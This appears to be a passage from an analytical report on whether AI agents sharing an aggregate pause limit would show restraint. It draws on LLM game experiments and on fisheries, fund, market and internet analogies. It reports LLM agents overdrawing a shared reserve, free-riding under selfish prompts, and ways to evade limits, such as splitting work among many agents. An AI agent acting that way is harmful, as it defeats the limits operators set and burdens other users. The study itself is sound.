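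The agents could not communicate or see one another's withdrawals, but they could see the level of the reserve and how much it was about to refill. The prompt gave each agent the goal of keeping its own supply going for as long as the run lasted. It included a warning that heavy use could reduce what the whole group had later, but no instruction to preserve the reserve. Each run lasted 24 rounds, although the agents did not know this.

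The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full. The researchers kept demand constant and varied only the refill rate. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average, with ten runs for each model and condition. The last column shows the calculated result for self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.90.

| Fastest refill per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 | Impatient self-interested users |
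|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% | 36% |
| 9.2 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% | 58% |

When the reserve could refill by at least 11 kWh, the agents could take everything they needed without running it down. Those runs show that the agents didn't take much more than they needed, but are not evidence of restraint. When the reserve could refill by only 9.2 kWh, restraint was necessary, and the reserve was nearly emptied in 29 of 30 runs. The agents had to use over 90% of their grid electricity in the second half of the run, so the same agents that had overdrawn the reserve bore the consequences.

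The sacrifice needed to prevent this was small. The four agents together could take about 9.2 kWh a night, instead of 11, and keep the reserve steady at half full. Ignoring some wear on the reserve, each would have given up less than half a kilowatt-hour, or under 5% of its night-time need.

GPT-5.4-mini groups requested about 9.5 kWh a night over the first 12 rounds, which was less than their full shortfall but slightly more than the reserve could sustain. The reserve refills more slowly once it is below half full, gaining only 6.9 kWh a round at 15 kWh, so agents that keep drawing at the same rate deplete it faster each night.

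Self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.95 would preserve the reserve at every refill rate. With a factor of 0.90, they would drain it about as badly as Grok did. The models behaved as if they gave too little weight to later rounds, but planning poorly or misunderstanding how the reserve refills would produce the same pattern. The calculation is approximate and considers only users who follow one fixed rule.

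At the lowest refill rate, raising Gemini's reasoning effort reduced its average shortfall from 46% to 10%. Raising reasoning effort did not significantly change the shortfall for GPT or Grok.

#### How close this is to a cumulative limit

The reserve resembles a cumulative limit because every withdrawal leaves less for all the agents in later rounds, including the agent that made it. An agent that takes more now gets all of the benefit but bears only part of the later loss. The agents also had to judge each other's behaviour from one shared number, the level of the reserve, as they would from a published count of tasks.

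A fixed allowance gives agents less reason to hold back than the reserve in the energy experiment did, because nothing replenishes it. Slowing down in that experiment would have increased the total supply, and patient, self-interested users would have done so. The models overdrew the reserve anyway, which suggests they would probably use up a fixed allowance quickly, at least when the prompt tells each one to look after itself.

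A pause would be a much clearer signal than the reserve, though, because the reserve ran down gradually and an agent that received less than it asked for could still get electricity from the grid. An agent facing a complete stop at a known count might plan more carefully. The experiment also had no groups larger than four and none that mixed models.

### Whether restrained agents lose out

Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint fails because agents that spare a shared resource lose out to those that don't. They cite no evidence for how quickly this happens, but part of the claim follows from arithmetic. In Huynh and colleagues' game, everyone in a group faces the same risk of disaster, so a player that contributes less always has a higher expected payoff than one that contributes more, unless the disaster is certain. Grok contributed the most and earned less than every model that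 shared a group with it. Similarly, a pause stops all agents, but the fast ones get more done before it.

Whether restraint then dies out depends on which agents people compare. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their experiments to simulate populations in which agents tend to copy others that earn more. In a population of six, all the agents played in one group, and they tended to copy Qwen because it paid slightly less than its partners. At a 90% risk, the resulting populations reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if every model had been equally common.

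When 30 agents were assigned at random to groups of six, copying at 50% and 90% risk favoured Gemini's strategy of contributing exactly an equal share. In this larger population, agents can see that groups without Qwen do better. As a rough calculation, suppose one Qwen agent joins 29 Gemini agents at 90% risk, and its group reaches the target in 11 of 30 games, as such groups did across the risk levels tested. The Qwen agent keeps about 9.5 units on average, more than the 8.6 kept by a Gemini agent in the same group. But most Gemini agents are in groups without Qwen, where they keep 20 each, so the average for a Gemini agent is about 18.

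The change came at a population of seven or eight agents. At a 10% risk, Qwen won in both populations. The winners also changed when copying depended only weakly on earnings or when the researchers removed one of the models, so the ranking matters less here than the reason it changed.

Willis and colleagues simulated a similar process with 512 users, who could copy another user's model and instruction. New groups of either 4 or 64 players formed repeatedly, and a few users switched at random. In the public goods game, the group doubles each contribution and divides it equally. In the shared-resource game, players choose between modest and heavy use of a stock that regrows. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying.

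| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Score, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Score, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the threshold game, groups of 64 had about the same final score as they would have had with no restraint. GPT-5.4 Mini with a Selfish instruction made up 80% of the users. Groups of four did much better than the 14% they would have scored with no restraint, although fewer than a fifth of their users were Collective.

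These results seem to contradict Huynh and colleagues' because the two simulations enlarged different things. Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population but kept groups at six, which favoured restraint, whereas Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups themselves, which favoured selfishness. If a fifth of users are Collective, about 18% of groups of four will have at least two of them, and those groups can do well enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 will practically never have 32, so no group stands out, and the main visible difference is that Selfish users earn more than Collective users in the same group.

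Huynh and colleagues cite Celiktemel and colleagues (2026), who found the same pattern in prompts. Prompts that evolved according to individual success ended in defection, while prompts that evolved under selection between groups stayed cooperative.

An aggregate pause rule that covers every agent puts the whole population in one group, which is the least favourable arrangement in both simulations. Suppose 20 of the 100 agents are fast and 80 are slow, so the total is exactly 600. The owners of slow agents see the fast agents getting twice as much done. Once one of them switches to a fast agent, a pause follows and everyone loses 10 tasks, but the fast agents are still 5 tasks ahead of the slow ones. Owners that copy whoever does best will therefore keep switching even as the population does worse.

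If smaller groups had separate limits, owners could see that a group that stays under its limit gets more done than one that keeps stopping. This would help only if owners compared results across groups and copied the behaviour behind the better results.

Reid and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible for one large population under one limit, but not as a general rule. The word "quickly" also has little support. Willis and colleagues say their simulation identifies where copying leads, not how long it takes. The simulated users know one another's results and switch freely, while real users may stay with a familiar product or never find out that someone else's agent does more work.

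### Trained habits and the choices of users and developers

Huynh and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to do their share unless told otherwise, but they did not test this. If they are right, the developer of a popular model could affect restraint far more than any one user. Everyone who used the model without changing its behaviour would get the same default, and selection among users could remove it only if they noticed that it put them at a disadvantage.

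Users can easily override such habits, however. One sentence about the player's own payoff cut Qwen's payments by more than half. In the threshold game, GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies held back 91% of the time under Collective instructions and 24% under Selfish ones. An instruction to finish a job as fast as possible could have much the same effect, even though it doesn't ask for selfish behaviour.

Users don't always want the most selfish agent. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) found that people who delegated a collective-risk game to artificial agents succeeded more often than those who played it themselves. In the earlier laboratory experiment, by contrast, human representatives gave less than people playing on their own behalf. Delegating to an artificial agent may help because people have to choose its behaviour in advance and can't react to each disappointing round.

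Developers whose tests reward completed tasks could also select against restraint, perhaps without meaning to, because a model that leaves permitted capacity unused will complete fewer tasks than one that uses it. Training for stronger reasoning may have a similar effect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games, although the large improvement in Gemini's management of the energy reserve shows that reasoning can also help an agent see why restraint is worthwhile.

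Willis and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, that developers could shift the outcome by training models to be more cooperative or by giving them default instructions that mention the group's welfare. If users could change these defaults, they would be subject to the same copying as any other instruction. Fixed defaults would survive it, but the restraint would then come from a rule imposed on all the agents rather than from tacit coordination.

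## Field evidence from fleets, funds, markets and networks

Fishing boats, investors, stock traders and computers on the internet all work under limits that their combined activity can breach. Each of these limits only partly resembles an aggregate pause rule, but the people involved had far more to lose than players in an experiment.

| Setting | What counts toward the limit | What happens at the limit |
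|---|---|---|
| Trawler fleets | The fleet's catch of protected species | The season ends for every boat |
| Money market funds | How much of the fund's ready cash withdrawals have used up | The fund may block or charge for withdrawals |
| Stock exchanges | The fall in a market index | Trading stops for everyone |
| Internet links | Data from all senders | The link drops data, and senders slow down |

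### A cap that closes the season for every boat

Trawlers that fish for sole in the Bering Sea also bring up halibut and crab, which they must throw back, often dead. Regulators set a cumulative cap on this unwanted catch, or *bycatch*, for the whole fleet. When the fleet reaches the cap, the season ends for every boat, even if much of the permitted sole is still in the sea. This pause can last for months.

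Abbott and Wilen (2006), in *Strategic Joint Production Under Common-Pool Output Quotas*, modelled how captains would respond. Each of N identical boats chooses how much sole to catch per day, h, and keeps to that rate all season. Its daily bycatch is

b × h^α, with α greater than 1,

so bycatch rises faster than the catch, because a captain in a hurry has less time to look for grounds with few halibut. The season lasts until the fleet has used up its sole quota or its bycatch cap, or until the last permitted day, whichever comes first.

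If one owner ran every boat, the fleet would fish just fast enough to use up one of the quotas on the last day of the season. Separate captains have a reason to fish faster. Suppose each boat's bycatch rises with the square of its daily catch and costs nothing to throw back. A captain who catches 1% more sole per day earns 1% more per day and produces 2% more bycatch. In a fleet of 12, this raises total bycatch by only a sixth of a percent, and if the bycatch cap ends the season, the season shortens by the same fraction. Each captain therefore earns more by speeding up, however fast the boats are already fishing, so all 12 fish as fast as they can.

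In Abbott and Wilen's numerical example, even two boats fish too fast, although throwing bycatch back is expensive, the nets catch fairly little of it and the bycatch cap is generous, all of which should encourage care. With five boats, the cap closes the season before the fleet has caught all its sole, and with 12, every boat fishes at its maximum rate.

Two obvious remedies do little in this model. Cleaner nets reduce the cost of sorting, so captains fish faster and the season usually gets shorter. A larger bycatch cap never makes captains slow down and sometimes makes them speed up. A charge on each boat's own bycatch works, but it has to rise with the number of boats. The published version, *Regulation of fisheries bycatch with common-pool output quotas* (Abbott and Wilen, 2009), also found short seasons and uncaught fish even with very clean gear. If an operator made its agents' tasks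 less harmful or raised their shared limit, the agents might likewise just work faster.

A fleet that fishes slowly catches more sole before it reaches the bycatch cap, so boats have more to gain from restraint than agents that share a fixed number of tasks. The bycatch cap is more like a limit on errors or losses, because careful agents could do more work before reaching that limit.

The fishery for yellowfin sole, a flatfish, fits the prediction. According to Abbott and Wilen, it used up its halibut cap in nine of 12 years and lost a month or two of fishing every year. In many years the fleet went well over the cap because regulators could not process the catch data in time to close the season. But early closures alone don't prove that captains were racing. Some observers blamed a growing halibut population, which would have made halibut harder to avoid even if no one was racing.

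### Sea State and the boats that shared their catch data

In 1995, owners of boats fishing for rock sole, another flatfish, hired a company called Sea State to help them avoid early closures. Federal observers on board were already recording what most boats caught and where. Sea State turned these records into a daily chart of bycatch rates and sent it to every participating boat, so captains could avoid areas with high rates and see who was fishing in them. The owners also agreed to track the caps themselves and stop fishing on time even if regulators were late.

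The fleet coordinated openly, through shared data, an agreement and peer pressure. Agents without a communication channel would probably do worse.

Gauvin, Haflinger and Nerini reported the first results in Alaska Sea Grant's *Solving Bycatch* (1996). Two of them worked for Sea State and the third for a trawler association, so they were not neutral. The table compares the same six weeks of the rock sole season before and after the programme began.

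| Bycatch | 1994 | 1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red king crab | 140,747 | 19,341 | −86% |
| Tanner crab | 308,299 | 304,227 | −1% |
| Halibut (tons) | 296.8 | 418.9 | +41% |

When red king crab catch rates rose early in the season, the boats moved west, where they found fewer of these crabs and about as much rock sole. But halibut and Tanner crab were generally more common there, so avoiding one species may have meant catching more of another. Agents that cooperate to keep one count low could likewise shift their activity toward something that nobody counts.

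#### How much of the crab result was cooperation

At about the same time, regulators closed a large area where crab bycatch had been very high. Abbott and Wilen (2006) acknowledged in *Bioeconomic Modeling of the Spatial/Strategic Interactions of Fishermen and Regulators* that critics attributed most of the drop to this closure. A simple comparison of 1994 with 1995 can't separate the two explanations.

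Abbott and Wilen therefore studied where individual boats chose to fish. Participating rock sole boats consistently sought areas with less crab, and their response to bycatch hot spots more than doubled. Sea State seems to have changed captains' behaviour, but it is unclear how much of the 86% drop it caused.

The rock sole fleet, however, slightly exceeded its halibut allowance in 1995 and exceeded it again in all but one of the later years covered by Abbott and Wilen's report. In the yellowfin sole fishery, which joined later in 1995, participants did not avoid halibut significantly more than non-participants. Boats started the season carefully and fished "dirtier" as it went on.

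Avoiding halibut probably cost captains more than avoiding king crab. Halibut live in much the same places as sole, so a captain who leaves halibut-rich grounds may also catch less sole. *Solving Bycatch* reports that moving away from king crab barely affected the rock sole catch. *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Voluntary Bycatch Avoidance Program*, a conference paper on Sea State, attributes the difference to how concentrated each species was, how long cooperation had to last, and the species' biology. If AI agents behave like these captains, an operator should expect more restraint when it means rescheduling a job than when it means giving the job up.

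#### The company that stayed out

One company with five of the 20 boats in the yellowfin sole fishery refused to join. Gauvin and colleagues estimated that these five boats took more than half the fleet's halibut bycatch in August 1995. That would be over three times as much per boat, on average, as the participants took. They subtracted the participants' reported bycatch from the official total to get this estimate.

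When they wrote, only a quarter of the halibut cap for the rest of the year was left. They expected the season to close with 40,000 to 60,000 tons of yellowfin sole uncaught, worth $24 million to $36 million. The participants had not quit yet, but they were tempted to because they were giving up good catches while the others used up the cap. Peer pressure had failed even though everyone knew which company to pressure. Agents under a pause rule that shows them only the total would not have that information.

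#### What boats did as the cap ran out

By the early 2000s, nearly all the factory trawlers fishing for flatfish belonged to Sea State. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Intra-seasonal Utilization of Spatial Bycatch Information*, Haynie, Hicks and Schnier used the trawlers' catch records from 2000 to 2004 to test whether captains became less careful as the halibut cap ran out. They estimated how much an area's recent halibut rate influenced a boat's decision to fish there.

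The answer depended on the fishery. In years when the cap was tight, boats fishing for rock sole and other flatfish on average clearly avoided halibut-rich areas only while more than half the cap remained. Once the fleet had used up its official allowance, about as many boats sought out these areas as avoided them. (Regulators sometimes let fishing continue by transferring unused allowance from cod boats.) Yellowfin sole boats, however, kept avoiding halibut-rich areas all season, most strongly in the middle. Haynie and colleagues suggest that peer pressure may work better in this fishery's longer season.

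Yellowfin boats still hit the cap, and the fishery closed early in 2001, 2002 and 2003. In 2001, over 20% of its quota went uncaught. Nearly everyone had joined Sea State, so there was no comparison group to show how much worse bycatch would have been without it.

Boats responded more consistently to halibut rates than to the expected amount of halibut. Sea State's charts showed rates, but the cap was set in tons. A haul with one ton of halibut and one ton of sole has the same halibut rate as a haul with 100 pounds of each, but it uses far more of the cap. An operator that publishes data to help agents stay under a limit should therefore probably publish the quantity that is limited.

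#### A cap that bans one method

Regulators sometimes restricted fishing gear instead of stopping fishing altogether. In part of the Alaskan pollock season, boats that reached the halibut cap had to stop dragging nets along the seabed, but they could keep using nets towed higher in the water, which catch far less halibut. In 1995, the boats reached the cap seven days into a season of about five weeks and kept fishing with the higher nets.

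In 1991 and 1992, some captains got around the rule by altering their nets to meet the legal definition of a midwater net while still fishing on the bottom. Regulators responded by treating 20 or more crabs on board as evidence that a boat had been fishing too deep, since 99% of observed midwater hauls in 1991 contained no bottom-dwelling animals. An operator could similarly ban only the riskiest kind of action once agents reach a limit, but it would have to check what the agents' actions did rather than rely on how the agents labelled them.

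### Giving each boat its own share

Regulators can also divide a quota in advance, giving each boat or group its own share to use at any time in the season. Boats can then wait without losing fish to their rivals.

Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, compared monthly catches in 39 US fisheries that adopted catch shares with those in 39 similar fisheries that did not. Catch shares slowed the race overall, but in fisheries for several species, boats sometimes caught minor species faster to leave time for more valuable ones. Fisheries did not receive catch shares at random, but a pattern across 39 matched pairs is stronger evidence than a result from any single fishery.

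The equivalent for AI agents is to give each one a separate allowance, which removes most of the need for tacit coordination. If the 100 agents each have 60 tasks instead of sharing 6,000, a fast agent can finish its 60 sooner but can't take another agent's. As with separate limits for small groups, some capacity may go unused unless agents can trade.

Captains may also have been able to fish more carefully than they did under shared caps. *Hidden Flexibility* (Abbott, Haynie and Reimer, 2015) studied a trawl fishery that replaced shared quotas with a cooperative. Its catch shifted substantially from bycatch to valuable species, as boats moved to different grounds, left areas after a bad haul and changed how often they fished at night. Abbott and colleagues point out that boats could have done all of this before the change but had not. Similarly, agents that race under a shared limit may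 be able to work more carefully.

#### Pooling the risk of a bad haul

Individual shares work less well when the harm is rare but large. Boats that fish for Pacific whiting catch little else, but one unlucky haul of rockfish can use up a boat's entire share. When the fishery switched to catch shares in 2011, many boats formed *risk pools*, in which members combined their bycatch quotas and agreed to rules. *Bycatch Quotas, Risk Pools, and Cooperation in the Pacific Whiting Fishery* (Holland and Martin, 2019) compares how the pools worked.

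One pool covered all the boats that deliver to motherships, which are floating fish factories. Between 14 and 19 of them fished each year. The pool split the season into as many as four parts, each with its own share of the bycatch quota. Boats in one part had to stop when they used up that share, which happened at least once in most years. This is effectively an aggregate pause rule for small groups, but the boats had other rules to keep them from reaching it:

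- They stayed out of nine areas with high past bycatch.
- They restricted fishing at night, when the unwanted fish tend to rise into the nets.
- All boats serving a mothership had to move if their three-day bycatch rate exceeded 125% of a set rate, or if one day's rate was double it.

Boats that deliver to shore could join a second pool, which relied more on individual incentives. For most species, a member kept half its contributed quota for its own use and put the other half into a common reserve. It had to use its own half first, and could then draw on the reserve only if its bycatch rate was no more than 120% of the set rate. Otherwise it had to stop fishing for seven days or contribute more quota.

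Behaviour changed most clearly where the rules were specific. The mothership boats made 6.9% of their hauls at night before 2011, but only 0.17% from 2011 to 2014. Factory ships that caught their own fish apparently had no night-fishing ban, and their share of night hauls stayed at about a quarter. The mothership boats also moved farther after catching rockfish than they had before 2011.

However, Holland and Martin found no discernible change in bycatch rates. Rates were erratic, rockfish were becoming more common, and avoiding rockfish sometimes meant catching more salmon. Boats may have been more careful but still caught as much rockfish because there was more of it. The evidence therefore supports using risk pools to change behaviour and stay within a limit, but doesn't establish that they reduce harm.

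In another shared-cap dispute, after regulators cut halibut bycatch by 25%, flatfish trawlers voluntarily saved 265 tons in a year, against a goal of 217. That figure comes from a representative of the fleet, in the trade publication National Fisherman's *Factory trawlers praised for halibut conservation*. The crews had also just seen what regulators would do if they failed.

Fishing fleets have several advantages over a large population of AI agents. A fleet often has fewer than 50 boats, the owners meet again every year, and observers record what many of the boats catch. Agents might follow a rule more exactly, but anonymous agents that each exist for a single job would have little chance to build the kind of cooperation these fleets did.

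### Money market funds near the 30% line

Investors in money market funds can't usually see who else is about to withdraw, but for a few years they could watch a fund approach a published threshold. These funds lend money for short periods, and companies and households use them much like bank accounts. From 2016, a US fund that lent to companies could charge investors up to 2% to withdraw, or block withdrawals for up to ten business days, if its *weekly liquid assets*, roughly those it could turn into cash within a week, fell below 30% of its total assets. Each fund published this percentage daily.

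A withdrawal uses up cash and brings the threshold closer for everyone who stays, so an investor who expects others to leave has a reason to leave first. Cipriani, Martin and colleagues warned in *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (2014) that the possibility of a restriction could itself set off withdrawals.

In March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, investors rushed for cash. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that investors withdrew faster from funds whose liquid assets were closer to the 30% threshold. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a group of US regulators, reported in 2020 that funds of this type for large institutions lost about 30% of their assets in two weeks. No fund blocked withdrawals or charged a fee. The run eased after the Federal Reserve began lending to banks so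 that they could buy the funds' assets.

The threshold may not explain all of this. A fund close to 30% also had less cash, which would worry investors under any rule. Funds for ordinary households faced the same threshold but lost only about a tenth of their assets, so the prospect of a restriction doesn't make every investor withdraw. Large institutions had more money at stake and probably watched the figures more closely. Software agents that can check a published total every second would be more like the institutions in that respect.

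Fund managers tried to avoid crossing the 30% limit. Some sold longer-term assets rather than use their emergency cash, because using it would have moved them closer to the limit. They stayed within it, but the sales put more pressure on a market that was already short of buyers.

In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission removed funds' power under this rule to block withdrawals, a restriction that fell on investors who were slow to leave. It also ended the link between fees and the 30% threshold and raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets to 50%. Institutional funds of this type must now charge departing investors for the cost of their withdrawals when more than 5% of the fund's assets leave in a day, unless that cost is negligible.

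This is probably the closest field case to racing without communication, but an investor who gets out in time escapes completely, while an AI agent that rushes its work still has to stop when the pause begins. The agent would have as strong a reason to rush only if finishing its current job mattered much more than anything it could do later.

### Trading halts that traders can see coming

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to stop trading when prices fall too far. Traders who fear being unable to sell may sell earlier, which pushes prices toward the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

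The best-known example is from China in January 2016. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5%, and ended trading for the day if it moved by 7%. The index fell by 7% on January 4, the first day of the rule, and again on January 7. On January 7, the 5% halt came less than 15 minutes after the market opened, and the index reached the 7% limit a few minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

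The speed of the second fall suggests that traders were trying to get out before the market closed. But investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Prices fell further later in the month, after the rule had been removed. Two days of trading aren't enough to show how much of the fall the breaker caused.

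Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* how a circuit breaker can make prices more likely to reach its trigger, even when nobody is trying to sell before anyone else. In their model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy shares. During a halt they can't sell shares to reduce their debt, however bad the news gets, so they cut their borrowing before the halt begins. To do this, they have to sell shares to the pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price. Prices therefore become more volatile and more likely to reach the trigger as they approach it.

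The comparable AI agent is partway through a job that a pause would ruin, such as a transfer between two databases. It might rush to finish before the total reached the limit, even if it was not trying to do more work than the others. An operator could reduce this pressure by letting agents finish or safely undo what they had started.

Studies of real markets have found mixed evidence for the magnet effect. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that Taiwanese share prices, which could move only a set percentage each day, sped up as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction and then normal trading.

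US markets also give little support. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell far enough to halt trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, but it never reached the next trigger, a fall of 13%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that it had found no significant magnet effect before the halts. Its members had helped run the system they were assessing, but their conclusion fits the Spanish result.

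Differences between the rules could explain some of this disagreement. Spanish and American traders faced a brief interruption, while Chinese traders who had seen the first halt were only two percentage points from a second that would close the market for the rest of the day. If so, a longer pause could backfire. In the single-round theory, a longer pause deters agents because each can help to avert it. But if a trader expects the halt anyway, making it longer gives them a stronger reason to sell first. A longer pause could likewise give agents a stronger reason to act first once the total is so close to the limit that they no longer expect the others to hold back.

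A trading halt also differs from a pause rule because it is triggered by price, which can fall sharply on bad news with very little trading. A limit on combined activity can be reached only if the agents themselves do more.

### Computers that slow down together

Internet senders are the most successful example of large-scale restraint. Millions of computers share links without knowing who else is using them, and most run software that slows their sending when a link gets crowded.

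In October 1986, the data rate between two sites about 400 yards apart in Berkeley fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40, as Jacobson recounts in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988). Senders were resending lost data, which added to the congestion. Jacobson's remedy was to treat lost data as a sign of congestion, and it became part of TCP, the standard software for sending data. In its basic form, a sender raises its rate by a small fixed amount while data gets through and halves it when some is lost.

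*Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance in Computer Networks* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) showed why this kind of rule leads to equal shares. Suppose two senders use a link that can carry 100 units a second, and both learn at the same time when it is full.

| | Sender A | Sender B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link full | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Both halve | 40 | 10 | 30 |
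| Both add 25 in small steps, link full again | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Both add 25 again | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the difference between them unchanged, and halving both rates halves the difference, so the senders' rates get closer with every cycle. If both senders instead subtracted a fixed amount when the link was full, the difference would never shrink. If both raised and lowered their rates by the same percentages, A would always send four times as much as B.

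Neither sender needs to know the link's capacity or how many others are using it. Agents under a pause limit could use the same method to approach an equal share of 6 tasks an hour without being told the limit or the size of the population. But senders find a link's capacity by exceeding it, and agents that did the same would cause a pause each time.

Networks have a partial solution in *explicit congestion notification*, which lets equipment on a link mark data to warn senders before it has to drop any. An operator could likewise warn agents when their total reached 550, still below the limit of 600. If every agent halved its speed at each warning, the total would move between 275 and 550 and average about 410. If each slowed by only an eighth, the average would be about 515, but differences in speed between agents would take longer to disappear.

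#### Why senders comply

Chiu and Jain's result assumes that every sender follows the same rule. In practice, a few operating system developers and large internet companies choose the rule for most of the world's traffic. This is much like giving every agent the same default, so the internet's stability is weak evidence that independent, self-interested agents would find such a rule themselves.

*Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) examined what would happen if each sender chose how quickly to speed up and how far to slow down, aiming only to get as much of its own data through as possible. With older versions of TCP and simple network equipment, the equilibria were reasonably efficient, because aggressive senders lost a lot of data and recovered from it slowly. With newer versions that recovered faster, aggression hurt the sender less, and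 the equilibria became very inefficient.

This suggests asking, for any pause rule, how much of the damage from going fast falls on the agent that does it. Akella and colleagues also found that network equipment could largely restore efficiency by dropping more data from the senders that took up the most room, without keeping a record of every sender.

More aggressive senders have since appeared on the real internet, although their designers had reasons other than greed. Google's BBR method estimates a link's capacity and does not treat every lost packet as a signal to slow down. *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues, 2019) reported that one BBR sender could take about 40% of a link shared with as many as 16 conventional senders, when an equal share would have been about 6%. BBR was already the default for YouTube, so one company's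 decision affected a large part of the internet's traffic.

Free-riding of this kind doesn't necessarily spread to everyone. *Are We Heading Towards a BBR-Dominant Internet?* (Mishra, Tiu and Leong, 2022) found that BBR's advantage shrinks as more senders adopt it, and predicted a stable mixture of BBR and conventional senders. Conventional senders still get some data through on a crowded link, but a pause stops every agent, so a population of agents could tolerate far fewer aggressive members.

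Users can also get more than an equal share without breaking the rule. TCP treats each connection as a separate sender, so a program that opens ten connections gets about ten times as much of a crowded link as a program that opens one. Under a pause limit, an owner could do the same by splitting its work among ten agents that each follow the rule.
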